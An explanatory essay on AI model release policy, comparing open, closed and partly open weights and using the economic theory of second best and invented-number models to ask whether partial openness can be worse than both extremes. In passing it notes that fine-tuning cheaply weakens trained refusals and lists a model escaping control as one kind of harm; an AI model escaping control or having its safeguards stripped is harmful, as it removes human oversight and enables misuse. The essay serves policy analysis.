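# Can partial openness of powerful AI be worse than full openness or full control?

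## What open, closed and partly open mean for an AI model

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model for its own staff. It can let the public send questions to a copy on its own servers, which is how most people use ChatGPT or Claude. It can also publish the model as a file that anyone can download, as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done. Most writers call downloadable models open and the rest closed, and they disagree about which is safer.

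Many proposals aim for something between full openness and full control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), for example, proposes tiers of openness, with each release depending on an assessment of its risks. The results of such a compromise need not fall between those of the two extremes. Whether they do depends on what the extremes and the compromise are, and people use the same few words, such as "open" and "closed", for rather different things.

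### Weights and the gradient of release

The most important part of a model here is its weights. A language model has an architecture, which fixes what calculations the computer runs and in what order, and billions of numbers, called weights, that are used in those calculations. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how far off the model's predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. After training, the weights hold nearly everything the developer paid for. Anyone who has them, the code that runs them and enough computing power has a working copy of the model.

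*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model into six levels, drawing on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can access any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The public knew about Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher but had no access to them. The next level is staged release, where the developer makes a system available gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners.

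At the middle levels, the weights stay on the developer's machines. With a hosted model, the user types into a web page or chat window and reads the reply. With an application programming interface, or API, the user's own software sends the queries, and the developer may also allow fine-tuning, which is training the model a little further on new examples. Both count as hosted access here, because the developer can see who is asking for what, limit or refuse requests, and cut users off. At the downloadable level, users get their own copy of the weights. A fully open release also includes the training data, code and documentation. GPT-J, from the decentralised collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, from a research community of more than a thousand people, reached that level.

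The order is imperfect. Staged release describes a timetable more than a degree of access, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up as an ordinary download. Gating, where the developer vets people before giving them access, can apply to both hosted and downloadable models, so the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023) puts gated and ungated downloads on separate levels. Solaiman considers a gate on a download a weak technical barrier, because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague, though it still slows the spread.

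### Why one scale is too simple

The openness of an AI system cannot be measured on a single scale, because a developer can open some parts of the system and keep others closed. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private but publishes their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input. DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify its R1 model and sell products built on it, but keeps the training data private.

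*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open. They are compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), training data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records (content filters, technical documentation, logs and audit trails), the applications through which people reach a model, and the labour that goes into building it. Data can be free to all, like the web archive Common Crawl, free for non-commercial use only, like the image collection ImageNet, or closed, like most medical records. Weights can also come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

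Their survey of models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, shows how the parts come apart in practice.

| Model | Weights | Code to run it | Training code | Training data | Usage logs and metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | public | public | private | private | private |
| Meta Llama 4 | public, restricted licence | public | private | private | private |
| Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B | public | public | public | partly open | private |
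| Google Gemma 3 | public, restricted licence | public | private | private | private |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | private | private | private | private | private |
| xAI Grok 1 | public | public | private | private | private |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | private | private | private | private | private |

The last column is the same in every row. Even when the weights are public, outsiders get no running record of how people use the model or where it fails. A developer can also share or withhold what it knows about a model's risks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a science of managing these risks will depend on openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Developers sometimes release weights without this other information. Özcan and colleagues point out, for example, that Meta released its most advanced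 open-weight series in 2025 with no public assessment against its own safety framework.

The components also depend on each other, which affects whether partial openness can go wrong. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what the hardware to run two large downloadable models would cost at early 2025 prices. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and power. Running the model at its original precision raised the cost to about $300,000. The hardware for DeepSeek v3 came to $256,000. Users can rent such machines by the hour, and small derivatives of DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Still, publishing the weights of a very large model first benefits those who can pay for the hardware, whatever they intend to do with it.

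Nobel and colleagues conclude that the value of opening one component depends on how open the others are, in ways that are not always predictable. For example, a company may publish its weights but charge for the cloud service, hosting platform and expertise that make them useful. Its customers may then depend on it more than the word "open" suggests. The example illustrates how partial openness might defeat its own purpose, but Nobel and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

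### Two kinds of partial openness

A single model can be partly open in several ways. Some of its parts may be public and others not, as with DeepSeek R1. It may also be available only to vetted users, or released to a select group some months before the public.

"Partial openness" also often describes a situation in which some capable models are open and others are closed. This is true of the world today and of some individual companies. Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not Gemini, and xAI published those of Grok 1 but not Grok 4.1.

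Half-open models and mixed regimes can each exist without the other. If every developer offered only hosted access and let independent auditors inspect the weights, each model would be half-open, but the regime would treat them all alike. If five of six developers with equally capable models kept everything closed and the sixth published its weights, data and code, the regime would be mixed even though no model was half-open. A criminal would then use the sixth developer's model, so the caution of the other five would do little to prevent misuse, though it might still be a considerable loss to people who would have used their models.

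Evidence about one kind of partial openness therefore does not automatically apply to the other. For example, a finding that gated downloads leak is about half-open models and does not show what happens when careful and careless developers share a market.

### Three kinds of full control

"Full control" is, if anything, more ambiguous. It can mean that one developer withholds its own model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring of 2026 because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. It can mean that only one developer in the world has a model that capable. Or it can mean that enforced rules bind every developer able to build one.

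A company that withholds a model controls that model but not the capability, because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, another company can freely publish a model that the first one judged too dangerous to open. A company that alone has a capability does control it while its lead lasts, but that may not be long. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Sole possession also leaves every decision to one company. Only rules enforced on everyone would amount to full control, and no such regime exists. For the gravest kinds of misuse, governments have mostly required transparency from developers without prescribing particular safeguards, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

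Full openness does not exist either. Nobel and colleagues think it unlikely that computing power will ever be available to everyone at little or no cost, and without it people cannot use much of the rest. Every actual arrangement is partly open. A fair comparison has to allow for the ways full control and full openness would fail in practice, because it is easy to compare a real compromise, with its leaks and loopholes, to an extreme that seems perfect only because nobody has tried it.

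### Worse by what measure

There are at least five things that one might want less of:

- misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, for instance to break into computer systems or to develop a pathogen;
- accidents, where a model fails or escapes control although nobody intended harm;
- lost benefits, meaning the research, medicine and business that never happen because people could not get a good enough model;
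- racing, where developers skimp on safety work for fear of falling behind;
- concentration of power, where a few companies, officials or states hold the decisive capabilities and nobody else can check them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond to misuse and accidents. Solaiman treats the tension between misuse and concentrated power as the central problem of release. Hosted access through two or three large companies makes misuse easier to police but leaves those companies in control of a technology that everyone else relies on. Publishing the weights has roughly the opposite effect. The same arrangement might therefore be the worst option for preventing misuse and the best for preventing concentration of power, so a claim that partial openness is worst means little without a stated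 measure.

Partial openness can be worse than either extreme even when harms and benefits both rise steadily with openness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from misuse is 0 under full control, 8 at the halfway point and 10 under full openness, while the benefits are 0, 3 and 12. Benefits minus harm are then 0, −5 and 2, so the halfway point is the worst of the three. How harms and benefits rise along the scale can matter as much as how large they are at the ends.

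### Why nobody can take back a download

Publishing a model's weights is the one step on the scale that a developer cannot undo. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026). Anthropic could do this because the models ran on machines under its control. If it had published the weights a month earlier, it could have removed the file from its website, but every copy already made would have kept working.

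A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy and run it without contacting the developer. According to Zhang, a developer that keeps the weights private can update the safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, revoke access or shut the whole system down. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this to other people's copies. A filter around the model is a separate program, so whoever runs a copy can leave it out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can weaken them cheaply, and Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer cannot repair the copies and has no list of who holds them, which Özcan and colleagues call having "no undo button".

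A model's weights can also become public without the developer intending it. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

Some users choose open weights because of this permanence. Solaiman and colleagues list stable access, an unchanging version and independence from outside parties among the benefits of running a model locally. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 overnight had no such assurance. But a developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, while publishing them is a permanent decision that also binds everyone else.

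The question is whether some arrangement between full openness and full control, for a single model or a whole regime, can leave the world worse off than either end would, on a stated measure or combination of measures. Such an arrangement would be an interior minimum. The theory of second best, a theorem in economics, gives a reason to suspect that one can exist. Compromises are often worse than one end, so we have to show that an arrangement can be worse than both, and under what conditions this would be true of powerful AI.

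## The theory of second best

The theory of second best shows that if an ideal outcome depends on several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting all the others may give a worse result than deliberately breaking some of them. It can therefore be a mistake to settle for as much of a policy as one can get, as people usually do when they cannot get all of it.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general result in 1956. They challenged the common advice to bring each market as close to perfect competition as possible. No real economy is perfectly competitive, but the advice seemed to follow from a theorem that perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

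In a customs union, countries drop their tariffs on each other and keep them on everyone else. This is a step towards free trade, but it can lead a country to buy from a costly supplier inside the union instead of a cheap one outside. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) recounts how Lipsey noticed, while reading about customs unions, that several economists were finding the same theorem in different forms. Lancaster worked out a general proof, by Lipsey's account that same afternoon. The printed article had enough mathematical slips that both men later reprinted a corrected version. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) acknowledges that Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had both made the point before.

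### The theorem and its proof

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) separates the mathematics of the proof from the economics. It starts with n quantities, x₁ to xₙ, which in an economy are the amounts of n goods. A function F(x₁, …, xₙ) gives the value of each combination, which here is social welfare. Making more of one good leaves less labour and material for the others. A second function, G, describes this limit, and the economy can produce a combination only if G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. The problem is to maximise F within this limit.

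The standard method combines the two functions into one,

L = F − λG,

and sets its rate of change with respect to each quantity equal to zero. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F rises as xᵢ rises, and Gᵢ for the same rate in G. Then Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every good. The number λ is the same for all of them, so dividing the equation for good i by the equation for good n removes it:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ.

These are the first-order conditions for the optimum. The left side is the amount of good n that would make up for losing one unit of good i. The right side is the amount of good n that the economy must give up to produce one more unit of good i. If the two amounts differed for any pair of goods, society could gain by making more of one and less of the other. Competitive markets make the two amounts equal because buyers and producers face the same prices.

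Now suppose that something beyond the policymaker's reach, such as a permanent tax on good 1, breaks one of the conditions:

F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ, where k is not 1.

The best remaining outcome has to respect this fact as well as the limit on production, so it enters the problem as a second constraint:

L′ = F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k × G₁/Gₙ).

Setting the rates of change to zero now gives Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the rate at which the expression in brackets changes as xᵢ rises. Dividing by the equation for good n, as before, gives

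Fᵢ / Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ).

The old condition for good i comes back only if μ is zero or if Hᵢ/Hₙ happens to equal Gᵢ/Gₙ. A μ of zero would mean that the broken condition costs society nothing. As for the other possibility, Hᵢ depends on how the value and cost of goods 1 and n shift when there is more of good i, while Gᵢ measures only the cost of good i, and there is no general reason for them to match. Hence Lipsey and Lancaster's conclusion that "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". (The Paretian conditions are the first-order conditions above, named after Pareto.)

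In the ideal economy, the price of each good has to reflect only its own cost. Once good 1 has the wrong price, people buy the wrong amount of it, so anything that changes how much they buy has an extra cost or benefit as a side effect.

Lipsey and Lancaster illustrated this with a country that makes good X, imports goods Y and Z, and must choose a tariff on Y while the tariff on Z is fixed. Under free trade, the tariff on Y would be zero. But if people use Y together with Z, as they use printers with ink, the best policy is to subsidise Y, because this raises the purchases of Z that the tariff holds down. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on Y is between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the tariff on Z.

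### A polluting monopoly

A market with two faults is a smaller example of how bad a partial correction can be. One fault is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a sale and so is not included in the price. The other is market power, a seller's ability to raise the price by selling less.

Suppose that buyers will pay 10 − Q for each unit of a product when Q units are on sale. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 3 worth of damage to the factory's neighbours through pollution. The total benefit to buyers is the area under the demand curve, 10Q − ½Q². Subtracting production costs of 2Q and damage of 3Q leaves

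welfare = 5Q − ½Q²,

which is highest, at 12.5, when the industry makes 5 units.

A monopoly that pollutes freely makes 4 units rather than 5. To sell one more unit, it has to lower its price on all of them, so each extra unit adds only 10 − 2Q to its revenue. It expands until this equals its unit cost of 2. Competing firms expand until the price falls to 2, at 8 units. A pollution tax of 3 raises the cost per unit from 2 to 5 in both cases.

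| Arrangement | Where output stops | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 10 − 2Q = 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 10 − Q = 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 10 − 2Q = 5 | 2.5 | 9.375 |
| Competition with the tax | 10 − Q = 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

The monopoly restricts output to keep its price high, but ignoring the harm to its neighbours leads it to produce more than it otherwise would. These two errors nearly cancel, so correcting only one is worse than correcting neither. Breaking up the monopoly without a tax removes the first error and leaves the second uncorrected, while the tax alone further reduces output that the monopoly already restricts.

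If the monopoly is there to stay, the best pollution tax is in fact negative. A subsidy of 2 a unit would bring the monopoly's cost down to zero and its output up to exactly 5, so the government would do best by paying a polluter to produce more. (This ignores the cost of raising the money. It also reaches the full 12.5 only because the example has a single quantity to get right. In an economy with many goods, some loss normally remains.)

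The result depends on how much damage each unit does. If the damage were 1 a unit instead of 3, breaking up the monopoly without taxing pollution would raise welfare from 20 to 24. If the damage were 6, the tax alone would raise welfare from 0 to 1.5. Both single corrections do harm only when the damage is between 2 and about 5.3 a unit.

The result also depends on which partial correction is chosen. If two firms replace the monopoly, each choosing its output in light of the other's, and pay half the tax, 1.5 a unit, they make 4.33 units together and welfare is 12.28, which is better than correcting neither fault. If the two firms pay no tax, welfare rises to 12.44, which is higher than under either untaxed monopoly or untaxed competition. The welfare losses in the table come from correcting one fault completely and leaving the other alone.

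By itself, the theorem implies only that when one condition fails, the best available policy generally departs from the other conditions too. It does not imply that partial improvement must do harm, or even that it is ever worse than no improvement. Showing that a halfway arrangement is worse than both extremes, as some people suspect of partly open AI, requires comparing all three outcomes, as the table does.

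### When the old rules survive

Wiens points out that many writers apply the theorem to any departure from the ideal, when its proof requires a distortion in the balance between two goods, like the one a tax creates. If the quantity of good 1 is simply capped, the extra constraint is x₁ = c, which does not depend on any other quantity. The Hᵢ terms for all the other goods are therefore zero, and the old conditions still hold for every pair that leaves out good 1, though the amounts may change.

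A fault in one part of an economy also does not invalidate the rules for an unrelated part. The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston made this objection in 1965, with separability as their condition. Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* defines a separable function as a sum of parts, such as g(x) + h(z), so that the effect of changing x does not depend on z. Lipsey accepted the objection but replied that he knew of few, if any, sectors that anyone had shown to be separable in practice.

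Separability is also harder to achieve than it looks. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, works through an economy with three goods whose contributions to welfare simply add up. One good has a fixed 10 percent tax, another is untaxed, and the policymaker chooses the tax on the third. The best rate is 4.6 percent. The goods are still connected because they use the same resources, and a small tax on the third makes the first less expensive by comparison.

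### Acting without the facts

To find the second-best policy, a government would need to know how every important market affects the others. No government knows this. In 1977 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a "third-best" rule for policymakers who know that something is wrong elsewhere but have no idea how to adjust for it. The rule is to do what would be right in an ideal economy.

A policy can be described by how far it departs from the textbook rule, in either direction. In an ideal economy, the best departure is zero. A fault elsewhere in the economy makes the best departure positive or negative, but the policymaker does not know which. Suppose it is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and the loss is the square of the distance from it. Staying at zero loses 4 for certain, while moving to +1 loses either 1 or 9, which averages 5. Losses grow faster further from the best departure, so a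 step in the wrong direction adds more loss than a step in the right direction removes.

Lipsey's main objection is that no real policymaker starts from zero, because every economy already has many faults and many policies. If policymakers do not know which way to change current policy, then by the same arithmetic they should leave it as it is, whether or not it follows the textbook.

Ng and Lipsey reach different conclusions because they assume different kinds of ignorance. Ng's policymaker thinks the best setting is equally likely to lie on either side of the textbook rule, while Lipsey's thinks it is equally likely to lie on either side of the current policy. With the numbers above, a policymaker at +3 who shares Ng's assumption expects to lose 13 by staying and 4 by moving to zero, and so should move. Ng's advice is sound when the textbook rule is the best guess, but there is little reason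 to think so in an economy with many interacting faults.

In Lipsey's three-good economy, a wrong guess about which taxes to remove can lower welfare. If one good carries a fixed tax of 10 percent, abolishing a tax of up to 9.6 percent on the third good lowers welfare. If the fixed tax is 100 percent, abolishing a tax of up to 61 percent does so. Lipsey also doubts that losses keep growing ever faster, since a huge tax on peanuts cannot ruin a society. At some point the losses must level off, and beyond that point Ng's arithmetic can reverse. In Lipsey's calculations this happens only at taxes of about 68 percent or more, and he leaves open whether it matters in practice.

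Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that the problem is limited, because a policy's side effects matter only in markets that are already distorted and that the policy noticeably affects, and few markets meet both conditions. Lipsey thinks close to 100 percent of economic activity is distorted to some degree, with causes that include differentiated products, incomplete information, missing markets and government rules. New technology makes the problem harder because firms cannot know in advance which research will succeed, so nobody can say beforehand what the best use of resources would be. A few large firms with high prices may serve the public better than many small ones if their profits fund research.

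Lipsey thinks advisers can still do useful work on narrower questions, such as how to cut emissions by a given amount at the least cost, as long as they watch for side effects. He also favours competitive markets by default, though a good enough argument can override this. He objects to applying standard advice everywhere. For example, if a poor country follows such advice and ends its sugar subsidies, subsidised American sugar may wipe out its sugar industry and leave the workers unemployed.

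### The fallacy of approximation

Philosophers took up the theorem because they often describe an ideal society and then ask what to do in the real one. When the ideal is unattainable, the option that shares the most features with it may not be the best one available. Goodin (2012), in *The Bioethics of Second Best*, imagines someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If none are for sale, this person would probably prefer a week-old black Jaguar to a new silver Toyota, although the Toyota has two of the three ideal features and the Jaguar has none.

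Goodin concludes that the second-best option need not resemble the best one in any respect. He presents this as a weaker version of the original theorem, which he takes to mean that the second best must depart from the ideal in every respect. Hammerton and Patra call his reading of the theorem a misreading. They are right about the proof, which shows only that we cannot assume a resemblance, not that there can't be one. But the misreading is understandable, since Lipsey and Lancaster themselves wrote that the optimum is attainable "only by departing from all the other Paretian conditions".

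Hammerton and Patra also deny that the car is an instance of the theorem. The proof uses calculus, so it applies only to quantities that can change by tiny amounts, and a car's make and colour cannot. The philosophers' point therefore has to be stated separately, as David Estlund did in his book *Utopophobia* (2019) under the name "the fallacy of approximation". When a set of conditions is valuable together, the fallacy is to infer that satisfying some of them is always better than satisfying fewer of the same ones.

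An example adapted from Estlund shows the error. A doctor prescribes pill A for a dangerous heart condition and pill B to relieve pill A's severe side effects. A patient who can get only one of the pills comes closer to following the prescription by taking it, but may be no better off. If the prescription were for eye drops and a rub for a sprained ankle, either one would be worth having alone. Unlike the pills, those two remedies are separable, because neither affects the other.

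Thresholds can produce the same failure. Hammerton and Patra describe a government that adds $1,000 to a pension if the saver pays in at least $1,000, and nothing otherwise. A saver who pays in $900 comes very close to the recommended plan but gets none of the benefit. This case falls outside Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, which assumes that small changes in the quantities cause only small changes in the result.

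Approximation can still be a reasonable method. Someone who does not know exactly what makes a car safe can reasonably prefer one with airbags and anti-lock brakes to one with neither. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that approximation may be safe if one describes the options in terms of things that are good in themselves, and if more of each is always better.

The polluting monopoly example partly supports his view. The untaxed monopoly corrects the fewest faults of the four arrangements, but its output of 4 units is closer to the ideal 5 than either 8 or 2.5, and welfare falls steadily as output moves away from 5. Approximating the ideal therefore fails if we measure closeness by the number of policies in place, but works if we measure it by the quantity that determines welfare. People choosing policies often do not know which quantity that is.

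Wiens applies the theorem itself beyond markets, since its proof does not require the x's to be goods or F to be economic welfare. The x's could be freedom, equality and security, with F as the overall value of a society and G as the limit on having all three at once. If a society cannot achieve the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should not assume that the ideal balance between freedom and equality is still right.

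The general argument holds, but Wiens's worked example illustrates it poorly. With the formulas he chooses, both balances reduce to the same equation, so a society that breaks one has also broken the other and cannot choose whether to keep it. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, applies the idea to the theory of knowledge and argues that more knowledge need not lead to better decisions, even when acquiring it requires no resources.

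In practice, the most useful question is which parts of a problem interact. Goodin borrows from Herbert Simon the idea of a "nearly decomposable" system, in which almost all the interactions take place inside separate units, so people can improve one unit at a time. Health care is only partly like this. A doctor can treat a broken leg without thinking about other patients, but the best way to protect someone from an infectious disease may be to vaccinate the neighbours. Housing and employment also affect health, but they belong to other ministries with their own goals. Goodin proposes judging such policies together, since an improvement by one ministry's standards can leave the population less healthy.

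## The argument that the middle can be worse than both ends

Full openness protects people by letting anyone who might come under attack use the same models as the attackers, with no company or state able to cut them off. Full control protects people by keeping capable models from those who would do harm. Partial openness may do neither, because attackers get the model while many defenders still lack it or the means to use it.

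The argument has four premises:

1. Each end works only if several conditions hold together.
2. The conditions interact, so meeting one of them may be worth little, or may even do harm, when another fails.
3. A middle course meets some of the conditions and breaks others.
4. What the middle course loses through the broken conditions is more than it gains from the rest.

If all four premises are true, the middle course is worse than either end. This is a stronger claim than the theorem of second best, which does not rank a compromise against either end. Somebody could accept the first three premises and still think the compromise is the best arrangement. So the fourth premise, that the loss is large enough to make the middle worse than both full openness and full control, needs its own proof.

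### What each end requires

Full openness protects people only if almost everyone can get the weights and has the computing power and skill to use them, and if defenders can act on what they learn.

Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, show how easily the later steps can fail. They imagine an organisation that trains a language model for a minority dialect and publishes the weights, code and training data under a permissive licence. It hopes that local developers and schools will adapt the model and depend less on outsiders. The release meets every formal test of openness, but the speakers may be unable to afford the computing power, or may not know that "open source" means they can modify the model. Even if local institutions do adapt it, they may lack the money and staff to maintain it, and so still depend on the organisation that built it.

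Many defenders cannot act quickly even on free information. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Such companies have been fairly safe so far because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this relative safety by making attacks cheaper, and most of these companies to spend more on defence only after an attack has hurt them.

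Full control works only under four conditions of its own. The rules must bind every developer able to build a capable model. The developers must protect the weights from theft. There must be no substitutes for the withheld models. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. Finally, somebody must be able to hold the controllers to account, because anyone with sole access to the most capable models could use them against everyone else.

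The lack of rules that bind every developer already limits what one developer's caution can achieve. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept the weights private. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. The benchmarks did not measure the risk that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less useful to a weapon maker. Still, Anthropic's caution could not stop people from getting a model with that level of general ability.

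The conditions for full openness mostly complement one another, as do the conditions for full control. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how organisations work, calls elements of a system complementary when doing more of one increases the returns from doing more of another. For example, guarding weights against thieves is worth much more if no rival is about to publish an equivalent model. If a rival does publish one, the result can combine most of the misuse of full openness with most of the lost benefits of full control.

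Accountability matters most when the other conditions hold, because a controller has far more power to abuse when its rules bind everyone and its model has no substitute. A government that tightens control without strengthening the checks on itself may therefore reduce misuse but increase the danger of tyranny.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let x be the share of people and organisations with access to a capable model, from 0 under full control to 1 under full openness. Suppose that the outcome for society is the benefit to defenders, minus the harm from misuse, minus the cost of concentrated power, where

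harm = 10(1 − (1 − x)⁴),

defensive benefit = 12x²,

cost of concentration = 3(1 − x).

These formulas are an illustration, not an estimate. They give an outcome of −3 for full control and 2 for full openness. When half of all actors have access, the harm is about 9.4, the benefit 3 and the loss from concentration 1.5, so the outcome is about −7.9, far below both ends. The outcome is worst near x = 0.35. Access has to reach almost 80 percent before the outcome is as good as under full control.

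The formulas can be interpreted as describing four potential attackers, each of whom has access with probability x and any one of whom can do the full harm of 10. The chance that none has access is (1 − x)⁴, so halfway along the scale, at x = 0.5, the chance that at least one does is 15 in 16. The benefit of 12 requires two defenders to both have access, such as a software company and the customer who must adapt its fix, and the chance of that at x = 0.5 is only 1 in 4.

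Now suppose an attack needs all four attackers, while either defender alone can secure the whole benefit. The harm becomes 10x⁴ and the benefit 12(1 − (1 − x)²). The outcomes at the two ends are still −3 and 2, but the outcome at the halfway point is now about 6.9, much better than either.

The formulas can also be combined in the other two ways. In the table, "early" means most of the harm or benefit arrives while few actors have access, and "late" means most of it arrives only once most actors have access.

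| Harm | Defensive benefit | x = 0 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | late | −3 | −8.3 | −7.9 | −4.0 | 2 |
| late | early | −3 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 2 |
| early | early | −3 | −3.8 | −1.9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| late | late | −3 | −1.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2 |

All four rows start and finish at the same values, so we can't predict the middle from full control and full openness, even if we know exactly how both would turn out. The middle depends on the shape of the curves. Outcomes can also differ between levels of partial openness. When harm and benefit both come early, the value at the halfway point lies between the values at the two ends, but giving access to a quarter of actors is slightly worse than giving it to none.

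### When harm or defence comes early

Harm comes early if one competent attacker is enough to cause it, especially if that attacker can pass on the results. A criminal who uses a model to write an intrusion tool can sell it to people who have never used the model. Harm comes later if an attack also needs something scarce, such as laboratory skill, because most of the first people to get access will lack it.

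Defenders can also benefit early. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox for every user who installs the update, even if no user has access to the model that found it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla dealt with in Firefox 150, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. But Mozilla has a large security operation with systems for testing, sorting and releasing fixes. Pesoli and colleagues argue that finding flaws is becoming cheap while checking reports and releasing fixes is not, and that volunteer maintainers of open-source software may get more reports than they can handle. The benefit also comes late when thousands of organisations each have to make their own repairs.

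The order in which people get access matters as much as how many have it, so two regimes that give access to the same number of people can have opposite results. If a vetting scheme admits hospitals and software maintainers first and criminals last, most of the benefit comes before the harm, and partial openness can be better than either full openness or full control. If a thief sells the weights on a criminal market, criminals get access first, and partial openness can be worse than both.

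Nobody knows the real curves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the effect of AI on the balance between attack and defence as an open question, and cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

A model of software security does produce a peak of harm in the middle, though on a different scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, consider a system with N undiscovered vulnerabilities. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one on average. A vulnerability is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If both put in effort d, the attacker finds d of them and the defender misses a fraction (N − d)/N, so the attacker ends up with

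d(N − d)/N

usable vulnerabilities. With N = 10, this is zero when neither side searches, 2.5 when each finds half, and zero again when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the general pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. More effort on both sides at first helps attackers, who exploit the gaps in the defender's coverage, and later helps defenders, who run out of gaps to close.

The scale here measures effort rather than openness, so opening up a bug-finding AI would follow the same curve only if it raised both sides' effort together, and far enough for defenders to find nearly everything. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repaired only half, the attacker would have 3.75 usable vulnerabilities at half effort and 5 at full effort, so the peak would move from the middle to the far end. Partial repair is probably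 the more realistic assumption for the many companies that are slow to install updates.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, give another formal example, a model of two states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If defence is much easier than attack, each state can deter invasion with a small army and little spending. As attack gets easier, deterrence requires more arms. Once attack is easy enough that war breaks out anyway, making attack even easier reduces the damage, because wars become shorter and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. States are therefore worst off between these extremes, where they spend heavily on arms and fight long wars.

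The two halves of this result have separate causes, the rising cost of peace and the falling cost of war. Bressler and colleagues derive both, and an argument about AI would have to do the same. They also warn against treating their result as advice, because states are best off when defence has a large advantage, and leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to be quick.

### Why a mixture might simply average the two

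One objection is that a world that is half open and half closed should have half the results of each. Suppose that one country makes every model downloadable, another controls them all, and the two have no contact. If the outcome per person is 2 in the open country and −3 in the closed one, and their populations are equal, the average is −0.5. More generally, if a share x of people live under openness and the rest under control, the average outcome is

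x × (outcome under openness) + (1 − x) × (outcome under control),

and no average can be lower than the lowest number in it.

This objection is correct about separate regimes. A mixture can be worse than both ends only if its parts interact or the mixing itself causes harm. In the illustration, the gap between −0.5 and −7.9 at the halfway point comes entirely from interaction, because attackers need only one member with access and defenders need two. Real countries also interact. An attacker can download a model in the open country and use it against a hospital in the closed one, where the staff cannot get a comparable model to defend themselves.

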